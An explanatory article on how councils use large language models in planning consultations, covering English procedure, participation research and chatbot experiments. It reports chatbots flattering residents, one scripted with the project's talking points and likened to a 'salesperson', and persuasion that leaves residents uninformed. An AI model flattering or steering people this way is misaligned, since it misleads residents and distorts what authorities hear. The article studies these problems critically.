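# Large language models in public consultation and deliberation on urban planning

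## How the public takes part in planning, and what language models are asked to do

Urban planning means deciding how land in a town may be used, including where homes, shops, roads and parks go and what an owner may build on a plot. Public authorities make most of these decisions, and in many countries they must first ask residents for their views. Residents reply in writing, online or at meetings, sometimes in their thousands, and someone has to make sense of the replies. Since about 2023, authorities have been trying out large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for parts of this work. Residents also use them to write to the authorities.

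### Written consultation in England

In England the planning authority is usually the local council, and residents encounter its planning work through local plans and planning applications. A local plan sets out where building may happen across the whole area in the years ahead, and under what rules. In a planning application, an owner or developer asks permission for a single scheme, from a rear extension to a few hundred homes.

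The government expects an authority to finish a local plan within 30 months of formally starting it, according to *30-month local plan process*. The authority must consult the public three times, once before the formal start and twice after it. *Engaging the public when preparing a local plan*, guidance from April 2026, gives the minimum length of each consultation. In the first, which lasts at least 21 days, the authority asks what the plan should cover and how people would like to be involved. In the second, it publishes a draft vision and a broad strategy for where growth should go, for at least six weeks. In the third, it publishes the whole proposed plan, with a map of the policies, for at least eight weeks. Anyone may comment in the first consultation, but the authority only has to invite certain organisations. In the second and third, it must also invite the residents and local businesses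 it considers appropriate.

After each round the authority publishes a summary. The government's *Plan-making regulations explainer* (2025), published before the regulations themselves, lists what the summary would have to contain: which bodies the authority invited, how it invited them, the main issues in the replies, and how the authority has "had regard" to those replies so far. Having regard to a reply means taking it into account, but the authority can still disagree with it.

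The finished plan then goes to a planning inspector, who examines it in public. People who commented on the plan have a right to put their views to the inspector in person. If several of them want to make much the same point, the inspector may ask them to nominate a spokesperson, a way of condensing many views into one that long predates language models.

This procedure came into force on 25 March 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Minister signs into law regulations for commencement of new plan-making system*, and the old one still operates alongside it. Councils with an old-style plan at an advanced stage by the end of December have until 31 March 2027 to submit it, as Merrick (2026) reported in *Plan submission deadline extended*.

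A planning application moves faster. Under the government's *Consultation and pre-decision matters*, the public normally gets at least 21 days to comment, and anyone may do so, not only the neighbours. The council must also consult certain expert bodies. Darlington Borough Council, for example, writes to next-door neighbours, puts up notices at the site and advertises in the press where appropriate. If the applicant changes the scheme materially, people get another 14 days. For a major development, the council has 13 weeks to decide unless the applicant agrees to wait longer, according to the government's *Determining a planning application*.

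A national scheme that took effect on 31 October 2026 changed who decides planning applications. Before then, many councils sent an application to a committee of elected councillors if a local councillor asked or enough people objected. Now planning officers must decide some types of application, and others can go to committee only if they meet national criteria. In *Planning changes coming into force from 31 October*, Maidstone Borough Council told residents that they can still comment, but that a given number of objections will no longer be enough to send a case to committee. Durham has also put the rules into practice, Bailie (2026) reported in *Changes to planning and highway committees*. The Local Government Association, which speaks for councils, fears that the scheme will weaken local democracy and wants the government to review it in 2027 instead of 2028, according to Eichler (2026)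 in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*.

The change affects only a small share of applications, because officers were already deciding 96% of those in England. The law firm Foot Anstey, in *The National Scheme of Delegation*, describes that share as stable since 2014. But the remaining 4% probably includes many of the schemes that people argue about. Residents now gain less from rallying their neighbours to get a case in front of councillors. Their remaining option is to make a planning point that the officer has to address, so it matters more than before that the officer sees it.

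### The American public hearing

In the United States, the familiar form of public participation is the public hearing. Practice differs between states and cities, but typically the city announces a date, its planning staff present the proposal to a board or council, and residents each speak for a few minutes before the members vote. English committees have a smaller version of this. In Maidstone, for example, a resident may speak for three minutes.

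A hearing, unlike a written consultation, lets residents listen to each other, but it favours people who can attend that evening and are willing to speak in public. *People Powered Gen AI*, a 2024 study by Williams, Beery and colleagues with the City of Boston, repeats a long-standing criticism by planning scholars that hearings and comment procedures have often failed to produce genuine participation.

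### What the officer does with the comments

Whatever the route, the comments go to a planning officer, who reads them and either advises the decision-makers or decides alone. In England these comments are formally called "representations"; "submission" is the plainer word for what one person or body sends in. The officer removes personal details before publication and sets aside points that planning law does not allow the council to consider. Torbay Council, in *Consultation process*, warns residents that it can consider only factors related to planning. These include loss of daylight but generally not a fall in the value of the house next door. The officer then groups the remaining points, writes up the main issues and answers them, either by changing the proposal or explaining why it has not changed.

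Few people who comment get a personal reply. Norwich City Council says in *Advertising, informing and consultation* that it receives too many comments to answer each one, but that it considers them all before deciding. For most people, the officer's report or the published summary is therefore the only evidence that somebody read their comments.

### Consultation, participation, deliberation

Planners and politicians use "consultation", "participation" and "deliberation" loosely. In a consultation, an authority publishes a proposal, invites comments and considers them before it decides. Participation is broader and covers any way for residents to take part in a planning decision, from sending a comment to sharing in the decision itself. In deliberation, residents exchange reasons with one another, based on shared information, before they form a judgment. England's written procedure involves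 almost no deliberation because people write separately. A hearing involves a little, though speakers mostly address the board rather than their neighbours.

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She described how surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds nearby. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. A survey could accurately record the women's answers, but changing them would have required discussing the options with the women.

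The example comes from Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, still probably the best-known text on the subject. Arnstein sorted the ways of involving citizens by a single test, how much power they gain over the result, and arranged them as eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's name for the group | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Manipulation, 2 Therapy | Non-participation | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
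| 3 Informing, 4 Consultation, 5 Placation | Tokenism | They hear, speak and advise; officials decide |
| 6 Partnership, 7 Delegated power, 8 Citizen control | Citizen power | They bargain with officials, hold most of the seats, or run the programme |

Consultation is the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, and she named public hearings, neighbourhood meetings and attitude surveys as its usual methods. She objected that consultation alone "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents asked why they had had no part in drawing up a Model Cities proposal. The officials running it told them that the meeting was itself participation, and called for a show of hands on each item, starting with whether people would like a health clinic.

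Consultation went differently in her other case, in Denver. Planners there had assumed that poor residents, overcharged by local shops, needed lessons in how to spend money. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and advice, and were often the only place nearby to cash a pay cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed with the residents on new credit institutions instead.

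Arnstein admitted that the ladder is a simplification and that real life might need 150 rungs. It also puts New Haven and Denver on the same rung, because officials kept the decision in both places, even though what residents said changed the programme in Denver. Most of the jobs that authorities now give to language models belong on this rung. A council that gets through its comments in a day instead of a month has not given residents any more power, so nothing has improved by Arnstein's test. Within the rung, the models could still make it more or less likely that a remark like the one about cashing pay cheques reaches someone who can act on it.

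### Language models and the cost of free text

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, and trained further to follow instructions in ordinary language. An officer can give it a letter and ask which points the writer makes, then ask it to translate or shorten the letter, without buying separate software for each task. This helps with free text, the part of a reply that people write in their own words. A spreadsheet adds up tick-box answers in seconds, but free text used to be slow to process because someone had to read it. One person writes that there will be nowhere to stop the van, another that Mum won't be able to get to the chemist, and both may be complaining about parking without using the word, so a keyword search misses them. A single letter may also make five separate points about five policies. In Greenwich, in London, 600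 respondents to the local plan made 3,000 comments, and officers had three months to process them and prepare a revised plan, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) by MHCLG, the ministry responsible for planning. Greenwich was one of five authorities to which the ministry extended trials of PlanAI, a summarising tool.

### The jobs, and an example

Williams and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found or foresaw uses that included chatbots that answer residents' questions, translation, summaries of long technical documents, images of possible streets, and simulation. Some early attempts went badly. A chatbot that New York City released in 2023 told users that landlords don't have to accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, although refusing them is illegal in the city. One Boston official worried that generative AI did something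 complicated while "making the complexity invisible and presenting a simple answer".

Interest has grown since. Esteban Moro and Ryan Wang, who reviewed more than 100 studies, found planners increasingly exploring AI for communicating with the public, among other things, as reported in Northeastern Global News' *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (2026). The London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, has opened an inquiry, *How is AI being used in planning in London?*

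Six jobs bear directly on what residents tell an authority. An invented case makes them easier to picture. A council proposes to redesign a shopping street, with wider pavements, trees and benches where cars now park. It could use a language model, or find that others have used one, in any of these ways:

- A chatbot questions residents about the scheme and follows up on their answers, for instance by asking someone who mentions parking when they come and how far they can walk.
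- The model sorts the submissions by theme (trees, trade, parking, bus stops) so that officers can count how many people raise each one.
- It writes a summary of all the submissions, a few pages long, for officers and councillors.
- It supports deliberation. Residents discuss the street with one another, and the model drafts statements that most of them might accept.
- It simulates residents. Told to answer as, say, a retired woman of 72 who rents a flat nearby and drives, it produces the opinion that such a person might give.
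- A resident types in three grievances, and the model turns them into a formal objection that cites the council's own policies.

Suppose the council receives 1,000 submissions. Of these, 600 support the scheme and 340 oppose it. The other 60 come from disabled residents who say the scheme would remove the only parking they can use.

"60% in favour" would be a correct report of this consultation, but an officer who read only that would not know about the 60 disabled respondents. "Some respondents raised concerns about parking" would also be correct, but it would group them with shopkeepers who want customers to be able to stop outside. The 60 told the council something more specific, and an officer can use a map and a visit to check whether there is another space close enough, with room for a wheelchair beside the car. The 600 submissions in favour have no bearing on whether such a space exists,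 and the totals don't show how many other disabled people use the street but did not write in.

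## Who takes part, and whether language models widen the circle

The people who write to a council about a street or speak at a hearing are a small part of those the decision will affect. Participants are representative if they resemble the affected population in the respects that matter to the decision. For a shopping street, those might be age, disability, whether people come by car or by bus, and whether they trade there. For a new block of flats, the affected population includes the people who would move in, many of whom don't live in the area yet.

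A consultation can attract many participants and still not represent the town. If 900 of 1,000 commenters are retired homeowners, another 1,000 comments from the same circle will double the number of comments and leave them just as lopsided. Sixty people chosen to match the town's population could give a better idea of what the town thinks, although any percentage from so small a group would be rough. Authorities usually report the number of participants because they know it, but they often don't know who the participants are.

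### Who speaks in 115 Californian cities

Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, identified speakers from recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings, held in 115 Californian cities between 2015 and 2024. One program transcribed the speech and another told the voices apart, so each stretch of text had a numbered speaker. A language model could then work out the speakers' names from each transcript, because residents usually introduce themselves or the clerk calls them up. It also marked each speaker as an official or a member of the public.

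The researchers looked up the public speakers in voter records, which give age, sex, party and an estimate of race. Speech recognition often gets surnames wrong, so they allowed for misspellings and matched about 70% of the names. They then checked the voters' addresses against property-tax records to see who owned their home. The comparison starts in 2018 because the voter data begin then.

| | Speakers | Registered voters who did not speak |
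|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| White, not Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Only about one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year. Those who speak are least representative in race, with a gap of 16 percentage points. By comparison, the white share of Americans who voted in 2022 was about 7 points higher than the white share of citizens old enough to vote.

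The small gap in home ownership would probably be wider if speakers were compared with everyone who lives in these cities, including people who can't vote, instead of only with registered voters. Martin and Venugopal cite a census estimate of around 55% for home ownership in California, well below the 70% among their non-speaking voters, though some of that difference arises because their property data cover smaller towns better. In an earlier study of planning and zoning boards around Boston, Einstein, Palmer and Glick checked property records in one town and found that owners were 78% of the speakers and 61% of the population.

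About a quarter of the Californian speakers appeared more than once, and they made 62% of all appearances. They were older than those who appeared only once, and more often white and male.

Land use and zoning drew more speakers than any other subject. Martin and Venugopal had a language model score nearly 97,000 comments on it, from -1 for clear opposition to development to 1 for clear support. The average was 0.14, slightly in favour, contrary to the stereotype of the planning objector. That average includes comments from developers and their representatives, who were counted as members of the public. In *PUBLICSPEAK*, Xu, Brown and colleagues (2025) built another tool for picking out residents' remarks in council recordings, but they don't count an applicant explaining a building project as the public. Opponents in California brought up traffic twice as often as supporters did, but both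 sides mentioned parking equally often, so a planning officer couldn't tell from the number of parking mentions alone which side was speaking.

### How reliable the measurements are

Software produced these figures at nearly every step, and it makes mistakes. Research assistants who labelled 1,300 speakers by hand for Martin and Venugopal agreed with the model 87% of the time on whether a speaker was an official. Where both gave a name, the surnames matched exactly in 74% of cases. When the model gave a completely different name, the name usually belonged to someone else at the same meeting, which distorts an average less than an invented person would.

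The matching was also uneven. By the researchers' counts, they matched about 55% of the names that software classed as African in origin and 68% of those it classed as white and non-Hispanic. This could make the speakers look slightly whiter than they were. Names classed as white and non-Hispanic make up 72.5% of all the speakers' names and 73.6% of the matched ones, a difference far smaller than the racial gap in the table.

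Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used a model for a simpler task, classifying each speaker as an official or a member of the public from short audio clips. Three people had labelled each of 1,761 speakers, and the model agreed with the majority 87.7% of the time, about as well as the labellers agreed with one another. It misclassified about 22% of the members of the public as officials. Its F1 score for identifying members of the public, which reflects both the speakers it missed and those it wrongly included, was 0.832 on a scale from 0 to 1.

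The researchers then ran the model on 1,565 meetings in five cities. Members of the public were 29.9% of the speakers but had only 18.7% of the speaking time. Correcting for the model's errors raises these figures to about 33% and 22%, but the gap remains. Part of the gap is deliberate, because officials run the meeting and residents get a few minutes each. Liu and colleagues chose not to identify anyone, so their method can show how long the public speaks but not the speakers' ages or whether they own or rent their homes.

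It is harder to measure whether any of this talk changes a decision. Planning researchers in the United States and China had GPT-4 score 4,416 transcripts of planning board and commission meetings, from 2006 to 2023, on four scales of 1 to 5 inspired by Arnstein's ladder. The averages were 3.2 both for residents speaking up and for officials engaging with them, but 2.5 for changes to the proposal under discussion and 1.8 for the board giving way, for instance by delaying or cancelling a project. Meetings where civic organisations featured more scored higher on all four scales, while those where property companies featured more scored lower on changing the proposal and giving way.

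That pattern fits Arnstein's complaint about consultation and may well be right, but the researchers checked it only by reading 50 transcripts and judging whether the model's scores and reasons seemed sensible. In the audio study, a model misidentified whether the speaker was an official for one speaker in eight, even though that question has a plain answer. How far a board gave way is less clear-cut, so small differences between scores deserve little weight. A newer model than GPT-4 might score the transcripts more accurately, but it still couldn't detect a concession the board made after the meeting, because the transcript wouldn't contain it.

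### The case for wider participation

Supporters of language models argue that the models make it easier to take part. A resident could read the plan in her own language, ask what "active frontage" means, say what she thinks instead of writing it, and have a usable comment in ten minutes. Democracy Technologies describes a similar idea for citizens' assemblies, in which a roughly representative group of people meets to debate a policy. A model takes in everything the assembly produces and answers other citizens' questions in easy language. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that automated moderators, if they moderate well, could make discussion among very large numbers of people realistic. That would increase the number of participants, but it would take several further assumptions to conclude that they would also be more representative.

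One is that people stay away because taking part is hard. Martin and Venugopal adapt a formula from the theory of voting, in which a person attends a meeting when

B + D > C

Here B is what the person expects to gain, which depends on how much is at stake and how likely the comment is to make a difference. D is the satisfaction of having a say, and C is the effort and expense of taking part, including time, travel and childcare. Language models mainly lower C. That helps someone who wants to object but struggles with written English. It does little for a tenant who thinks the council listens only to owners, because her B is close to zero and an easier form doesn't change that. The council could raise B by acting on what tenants have already told it.

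The argument also assumes that the model removes one difficulty without creating another. A plain-language answer helps only if it is correct, and New York's chatbot misstated the law to landlords and tenants in plain language. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that speech recognition makes more errors with non-standard dialects. In their own test on 593 speakers, a model was right 85.7% of the time when given the recording and 81.8% when given only an automatic transcript, and the transcripts did worse still on noisy recordings of public comment. Residents who dictate their comments should therefore see the text before sending it, because transcription errors could misrepresent the people dictation is meant to help.

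The hope that language models will widen participation also assumes that the people they help are the ones who were missing. The closest evidence comes from remote attendance, which also makes it easier to take part. During the pandemic, 96 of the Californian cities let residents comment live by video or telephone, and 61 of them later stopped, at different times and often for incidental reasons such as an expired software contract. Martin and Venugopal compared cities that had stopped with cities that had not stopped yet. They estimated that ending remote comment reduced the number of public speakers at a meeting by about 1.8 out of 16, but the true effect could be anything from five fewer to two more. They found no clear change in the speakers' age, sex, race or party.

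Opposite effects in different cities may cancel out in the average. In cities where the speakers had been older, their average age fell by 3.6 years once people had to come in person. In cities with younger speakers, it rose by almost six years, though that result is less certain. Remote access may have helped people with poor mobility in some places and people with jobs and children in others. Martin and Venugopal conclude that easier attendance brings "more speakers, but not necessarily more representative ones".

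The same could easily happen with language models, because regular commenters can use them too. Suppose 80 owners and 20 renters comment on a scheme, and a new tool raises participation by half in both groups. The council then hears from 120 owners and 30 renters, so owners are still 80% of the commenters. The renters' share rises only if the tool increases participation by a larger percentage among renters than among owners.

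Translation has the best chance of passing that test, because people who already read the official language well don't need it. A button that drafts objections is less likely to pass, because people who already comment often, such as some retired homeowners, will quickly find it.

Even if all this goes well, a comment from someone new still has to survive the summary that officers read.

### The AI penalty

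People must also be willing to take part once they hear that AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this with 1,850 adults in Germany, sampled to match the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating. The descriptions assigned three tasks, chosen at random, to AI tools and the other three to human moderators, but were otherwise almost identical in wording. After each one, the researchers asked how interested the person would be in joining such a session.

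With human moderators, 47.4% of the answers were on the willing side of the scale, compared with 40.0% with AI. Expectations of quality were also lower for AI, with 47.5% of the answers favourable, compared with 56.9% for human moderators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the difference an AI penalty. People were especially hesitant about AI summarising and organising arguments, which is the work researchers most want to give it. They rated AI and humans about the same for fact-checking.

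The researchers also asked the 761 people who had shown little or no interest in an AI-run session to explain why. They used a language model to sort the answers and found that 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, while 13% said they would rather deal with humans. The penalty was larger among people who saw great risks in AI and smaller among those who saw benefits. General feelings about technology made no difference. Across the study as a whole, income and education did not predict willingness to take part, so this divide may exist in every neighbourhood and income group. A council could recruit the right mix of ages, sexes and property owners and still miss many of the people who distrust AI.

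The German experiment used a hypothetical invitation, and people often like something more once they have tried it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes discussions on a Stanford platform in which participants rated an automated moderator about as highly as a human one on several measures. It also notes that research on the question is still limited. These ratings are compatible with the German findings because they come from people who had already joined a discussion, while the German experiment concerns people who might not join one.

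An AI interviewer may help shy residents take part in a consultation but put others off. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), which tested one, many participants found the AI easier to talk to than a human who might judge them. Others avoided sensitive subjects because they worried about anonymity, and there was a fear that the AI might "change my words".

There is little later evidence on planning itself. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) extended the idea of a penalty to the United States and Britain, but they asked about messages from political campaigns. People who resent a campaign for sending a chatbot to win their vote may still be willing to comment on a bus lane. The German figures don't transfer directly to written consultation, where the penalty is probably smaller because residents can write the same letter as before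 and the model works on it afterwards in the planning office. Keeping a route that avoids the model altogether would be safer, and PlanAI, the summarising tool on trial in England, has an opt-out.

### What reweighting can repair

If the mix of people who commented doesn't match the population, the council can correct the proportions afterwards by weighting the replies, as pollsters routinely do. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the replies.

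Suppose owners write 80% of the comments on a proposed block of flats and renters write the other 20%, but each group makes up half of the residents. Each owner's comment gets a weight of 50/80, or 0.625, and each renter's gets 50/20, or 2.5. Out of 100 comments, the 80 from owners then count as 50, and the 20 from renters also count as 50.

This can change the headline. Say that 60 of the 80 owners oppose the flats, and 5 of the 20 renters do.

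| | Comments | Opposed | Weight | Opposed, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 80 | 60 | 0.625 | 37.5 |
| Renters | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | | 50 |

The unweighted count shows 65% against the flats. After weighting, it is an even split.

The correction makes the result less precise because each renter's comment now counts for more. If one of the 20 had written the opposite, the result would move by 2.5 points instead of one. A standard approximation for the loss of precision divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 10,000 divided by 156.25, or 64. The 100 weighted comments are about as informative as 64 from a random sample with the right mix, and only if the renters who wrote in think like the renters who didn't. That is a bold assumption about people who chose to comment, since the 20 may all belong to one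 tenants' group.

The council also has to know who wrote each comment. PlanAI can map respondents' addresses, but an address doesn't show whether someone rents. The council can't weight comments for distrust of AI without knowing how common that distrust is in the town and which commenters share it.

Weighting also cannot add a point that nobody made. If none of the 20 renters works nights, nobody will have mentioned that building work starting at seven in the morning would disturb people who have just gone to bed, and multiplying the renters' comments by 2.5 will not add that objection. If no renters had commented at all, the weight could not be calculated, because the formula would divide by zero. One proposed way to fill such gaps is to use simulated residents, which are language models that answer as invented people, but their answers are only guesses at what a night worker would say.

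Weights also make sense for questions such as "what share of residents want the flats?", where each person's answer should count equally. But a planning officer mostly has to deal with reasons, and giving a renter's response a weight of 2.5 doesn't make the reasons in it any better. In Denver, for example, the planners needed to hear about the pay cheques only once, from someone who knew.

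## Asking residents for their views through a chatbot

A chatbot can ask residents to explain their comments, which an online form usually doesn't do. If a resident types only "parking", the chatbot can ask what she means, and her answer might include a reason that no planner had thought to put on a questionnaire. The chatbot will usually also answer her questions about the scheme, and its answers may change her opinion before she has finished explaining it.

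### Three things one conversation can do

A chatbot informs a resident when it tells her something true about the scheme that she didn't know, such as where the disabled parking bays will go. It draws out a view when its questions help her say what she already thinks and why. It changes her view when she ends up with a different opinion than she would have held without the conversation.

A chatbot can give residents information, draw out their views and change those views, and each of these effects needs a different check. A planning officer can compare the information with the plan. To check how well the chatbot draws out views, someone has to compare what people tell it with what they write on an ordinary form. Changes in people's views are the hardest to measure because people often give slightly different answers when asked twice, so a fair test needs a second group who answer twice without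 using the chatbot.

Suppose a woman opposes the redesign of the invented shopping street because her father could no longer park there. The chatbot tells her that two disabled bays will move to a side street 40 metres away, and she drops her objection. If the bays are really in the plan, this is an ordinary change of mind based on better information, like the one Arnstein imagined for the mothers who wanted playgrounds. If the chatbot instead persuades her by saying that many people worry about parking at first and then come to love their new street, she has learned nothing about where her father can park, but the council still records one fewer objection.

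Even with the honest version, the council never hears about the father, who may not manage 40 metres. A chatbot would avoid this if it asked for her view and saved it before answering questions.

### How to build one

Most of these chatbots are ordinary language models with a long set of written instructions, called a prompt, that the resident doesn't see. Borchers, Uba and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitating Urban Participation Project with Generative AI to Support Citizen Engagement*, built one at the University of Hamburg with a four-part prompt: the chatbot's role, facts about the project, rules for how to behave, and a description of the people it will be talking to. Each time a resident writes, the program sends the model this prompt and the whole conversation so far. The model can therefore refer to the resident's earlier remarks, but it has no access to other residents' comments unless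 the designers add them.

Facts about one street fit into a prompt, but a council's full set of policies may not. When the policies are too long, designers use retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages that best match the question and passes only those to the model. The search can miss the right passage, or the model can misinterpret it.

A chatbot's follow-up questions also need limits. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) fixed the main questions in advance and let the model write only the follow-ups. One component checked whether the person had already answered the next question, another reworded that question to fit what the person had said, and a third asked for more detail.

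The Hamburg prototype only shows a map of the site beside the conversation. City Voices, a platform described by Zali, Ghanbarei Baba ahmadi and colleagues (2026) in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Assessment and Mapping*, tries to place the comments on the map itself. Residents write freely, and a program picks out the place names, looks up their coordinates and plots each message as a point. In an ordinary map survey residents place the pins themselves, but City Voices will put "the crossing by the library" in the right place only if the program can identify which library the resident means.

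### Informing residents

In April 2026, Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby tested an informing chatbot in Ravensthorpe, in the north of England, with residents who rarely take part in debates about climate policy (*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action*, 2026). It could search scientific, national, regional and council documents. One group of 14 residents worked out proposals for local climate action without the chatbot. A week later, another group of 15 did the same with the chatbot available, and facilitators typed in the residents' questions and read out the replies.

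Two council officers and an outside researcher scored all 42 proposals without knowing which group had written them. The proposals written with the chatbot scored about 37% higher on average, mainly because fewer were very weak. But only one group used the chatbot and only one worked without it, so one well-informed or persuasive resident could account for part of the gap. A chatbot that draws on council documents may also steer people towards proposals that council officers like, although the outside researcher's scores showed a larger gap than the officers' did.

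The group with the chatbot produced fewer proposals than the group without it, 18 against 24, because waiting for the chatbot's answers slowed the discussion. On average, residents in both groups felt they knew more about climate change afterwards, but some who had used the chatbot felt they knew less. The charity that ran the sessions worried that people might stop trusting their own experience. That would seriously harm a consultation, because the council is asking residents for that experience.

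The chatbot's answers to residents also have to be correct. In a six-week project with the company Faculty AI, the English planning ministry built a chatbot to answer questions about local plans. It was right 59% of the time on how many homes a plan provided for, 76% on how long the plan would last, and 43% on climate change, according to UKAuthority's *Digital planning team claims breakthroughs with AI*. A newer model would probably do better, but a council should test one on its own documents before residents rely on its answers.

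### Chatbots as interviewers

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether chatbots can draw out fuller answers, though on subjects other than planning. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, randomly assigned 1,800 American adults to a standard web survey or to one of two versions with a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot asked people to elaborate, and their answers to the opinion questions were more specific and more often gave reasons. The survey took six minutes on average instead of three, and an additional two or three people in a hundred dropped out around the first question.

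The extra text contained few words that other respondents weren't already using, so the follow-up questions may have made individual answers fuller without adding many new points overall. But this measure is crude, because someone can make a new point in ordinary words, such as "the shop cashes my cheque".

In the other version, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the person whether it had understood correctly. When people gave reasons for their view of the economy, they confirmed the chatbot's category about 96% of the time, but human coders who checked a sample agreed with it only about 67% of the time. People tend to say yes to a suggestion that is roughly right, so a resident's "yes" is weaker evidence than it seems that the chatbot understood them. The same problem affects summaries that residents can correct before submitting them. The fieldwork was done in July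 2024 with an even older model, so today's models would probably categorise better, but people would still tend to say yes.

Guven and colleagues compared a chatbot with human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts. In the interviews, 41 university students answered questions by text chat about times when they had needed help with their studies.

| Average per interview | Chatbot | Human interviewer |
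|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The chatbot collected more text mainly because it needed three seconds to write the next question, while the human interviewers needed about 39. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but with so few students, the humans could also have had a real advantage in specificity of more than half a point. Five of the 20 students the chatbot interviewed skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody skipped a question from a human. It may be easier to refuse a machine, which would help a resident who doesn't want to discuss her health. Or the students may just have been tired, because the chatbot often kept asking questions until it reached the limit.

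Chatbots asking too many questions is a recurring problem. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had 571 people in Germany take an AI interview about migration and then a standard questionnaire. Those who finished the interview rated it at least as highly as the questionnaire. Before the study, the researchers had tried switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5, but with the same instructions it asked too many follow-ups and made the interviews far too long, so they switched back. A council that upgrades its model during a consultation could have the same problem, and would also be questioning later respondents differently from earlier ones.

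### Prototypes for planning

Borchers and colleagues tested their Hamburg prototype on a fictional project with 24 people. Each person tried a version with the chatbot and a version that only recorded comments, in random order. Of the 24, 23 preferred the chatbot. On average they rated it almost 5 out of 6 for improving their contributions, but nobody else judged whether the contributions were better. Seven people complained that the chatbot repeated what they had said or added too little.

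One participant found the follow-up questions "a bit exhausting" but added that "the real idea only emerged through the interaction with the bot". An officer who received that idea could not tell whether the chatbot had drawn it out or suggested it. The prompt also had the chatbot stress citizens' influence on the result. A council that has promised only to consider comments should leave that instruction out.

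City Voices has not been tested with residents. It had no users, so Zali and colleagues filled it with 2,000 tweets about public transport in Montreal. They report no figures for how often it placed messages correctly. Planners can also ask its chatbot what residents think. If a planner asked for the main complaints about buses, the chatbot would find messages that resemble the question and write an answer from them. Because it would not count the complaints, its answer would not reliably show which were most common.

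Three councils in south-west England ran a map-based consultation without a chatbot interviewer. More than 1,400 residents took part, and 69% of them had never joined a consultation on the area's joint plan before, according to *Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon improve analysis with AI* (2025). The councils used plain language, short questions, posters, drop-in events and paid social media, and used AI only afterwards, to tag and summarise the answers. People under 35 were still under-represented. A council that mainly wants to reach new people could start with these cheaper methods.

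### A street redesign in an invented city

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues describe the most detailed experiment on planning in *Beyond the Townhall* (2026). They adapted a real street redesign from Lausanne, Switzerland, with new cycle lanes, trees and benches and less parking, and set it in an invented city. They recruited 200 people online from European countries other than Switzerland to play the city's residents.

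All 200 participants got the same facts on six topics, including traffic, parking and a "sponge" pavement that lets rainwater through. Of these, 101 people read the facts as text with still images, much as they would on a council website. The other 99 watched 360-degree videos of a walk along the street, in which a narrator linked each fact to something visible in the scene. Both groups wrote down what they remembered, talked to two chatbots, and voted on the scheme.

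The video group remembered more than the text group. Their recollections averaged 22.3 words, compared with 15.9, and contained more correct figures. On the new trees, the text group more often recalled the lost parking, while the video group recalled more of the environmental benefits. Later, 68% of the video group sent the city a positive comment, compared with 53% of the text group. The format of the information may therefore have affected how positive the comments were before a chatbot gave any response.

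The first chatbot, Flo, answered factual questions. The second, Gustavo, helped people reflect on the scheme and was instructed to repeat back what they said and ask open questions. Participants sent an average of 4.7 messages to Flo and 7.8 to Gustavo. Everyone used Flo first, so the order may have contributed to the difference, but the instructions are the more likely explanation because Flo was told to answer and then end the conversation.

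When people asked Flo about one of the six topics, 75% of their questions went beyond the material they had seen. Some of these questions would be useful to a planner before building starts. One person asked whether the new trees would root properly, as urban trees often fail, and another asked who would clear up the leaves.

About 60% found the chatbots moderately or very helpful, and 53% had high trust in the chatbots' responses. Eight people complained, without being asked, that the chatbots flattered them or agreed too readily. One said the chatbot Gustavo called them insightful "as often as possible". Others felt the chatbots favoured the project, and one compared them to a "salesperson".

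That person had a point. Besides the facts, both chatbots had prepared answers to common questions, such as Gustavo's on parking, and Hausladen and colleagues say these contained the project's own talking points. The answers acknowledged a concern and then made the case for the scheme, and some attributed objections to habit.

97% of the video group and 95% of the text group approved the scheme. Approval that high left little room for the video, or anything else, to make a difference. Almost everyone talked to both chatbots, and there was no comparison group without them, so the experiment cannot show whether the script changed any votes.

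The researchers found these conversations friendlier than newspaper comments on the real Lausanne project. Half of the 64 comments were negative, compared with 14% of the messages to the chatbots. The researchers suggest that the design of comment sections partly explains the difference, but it probably matters more that none of the 200 participants would lose a parking space.

### Can a chatbot shift opinion on a local scheme?

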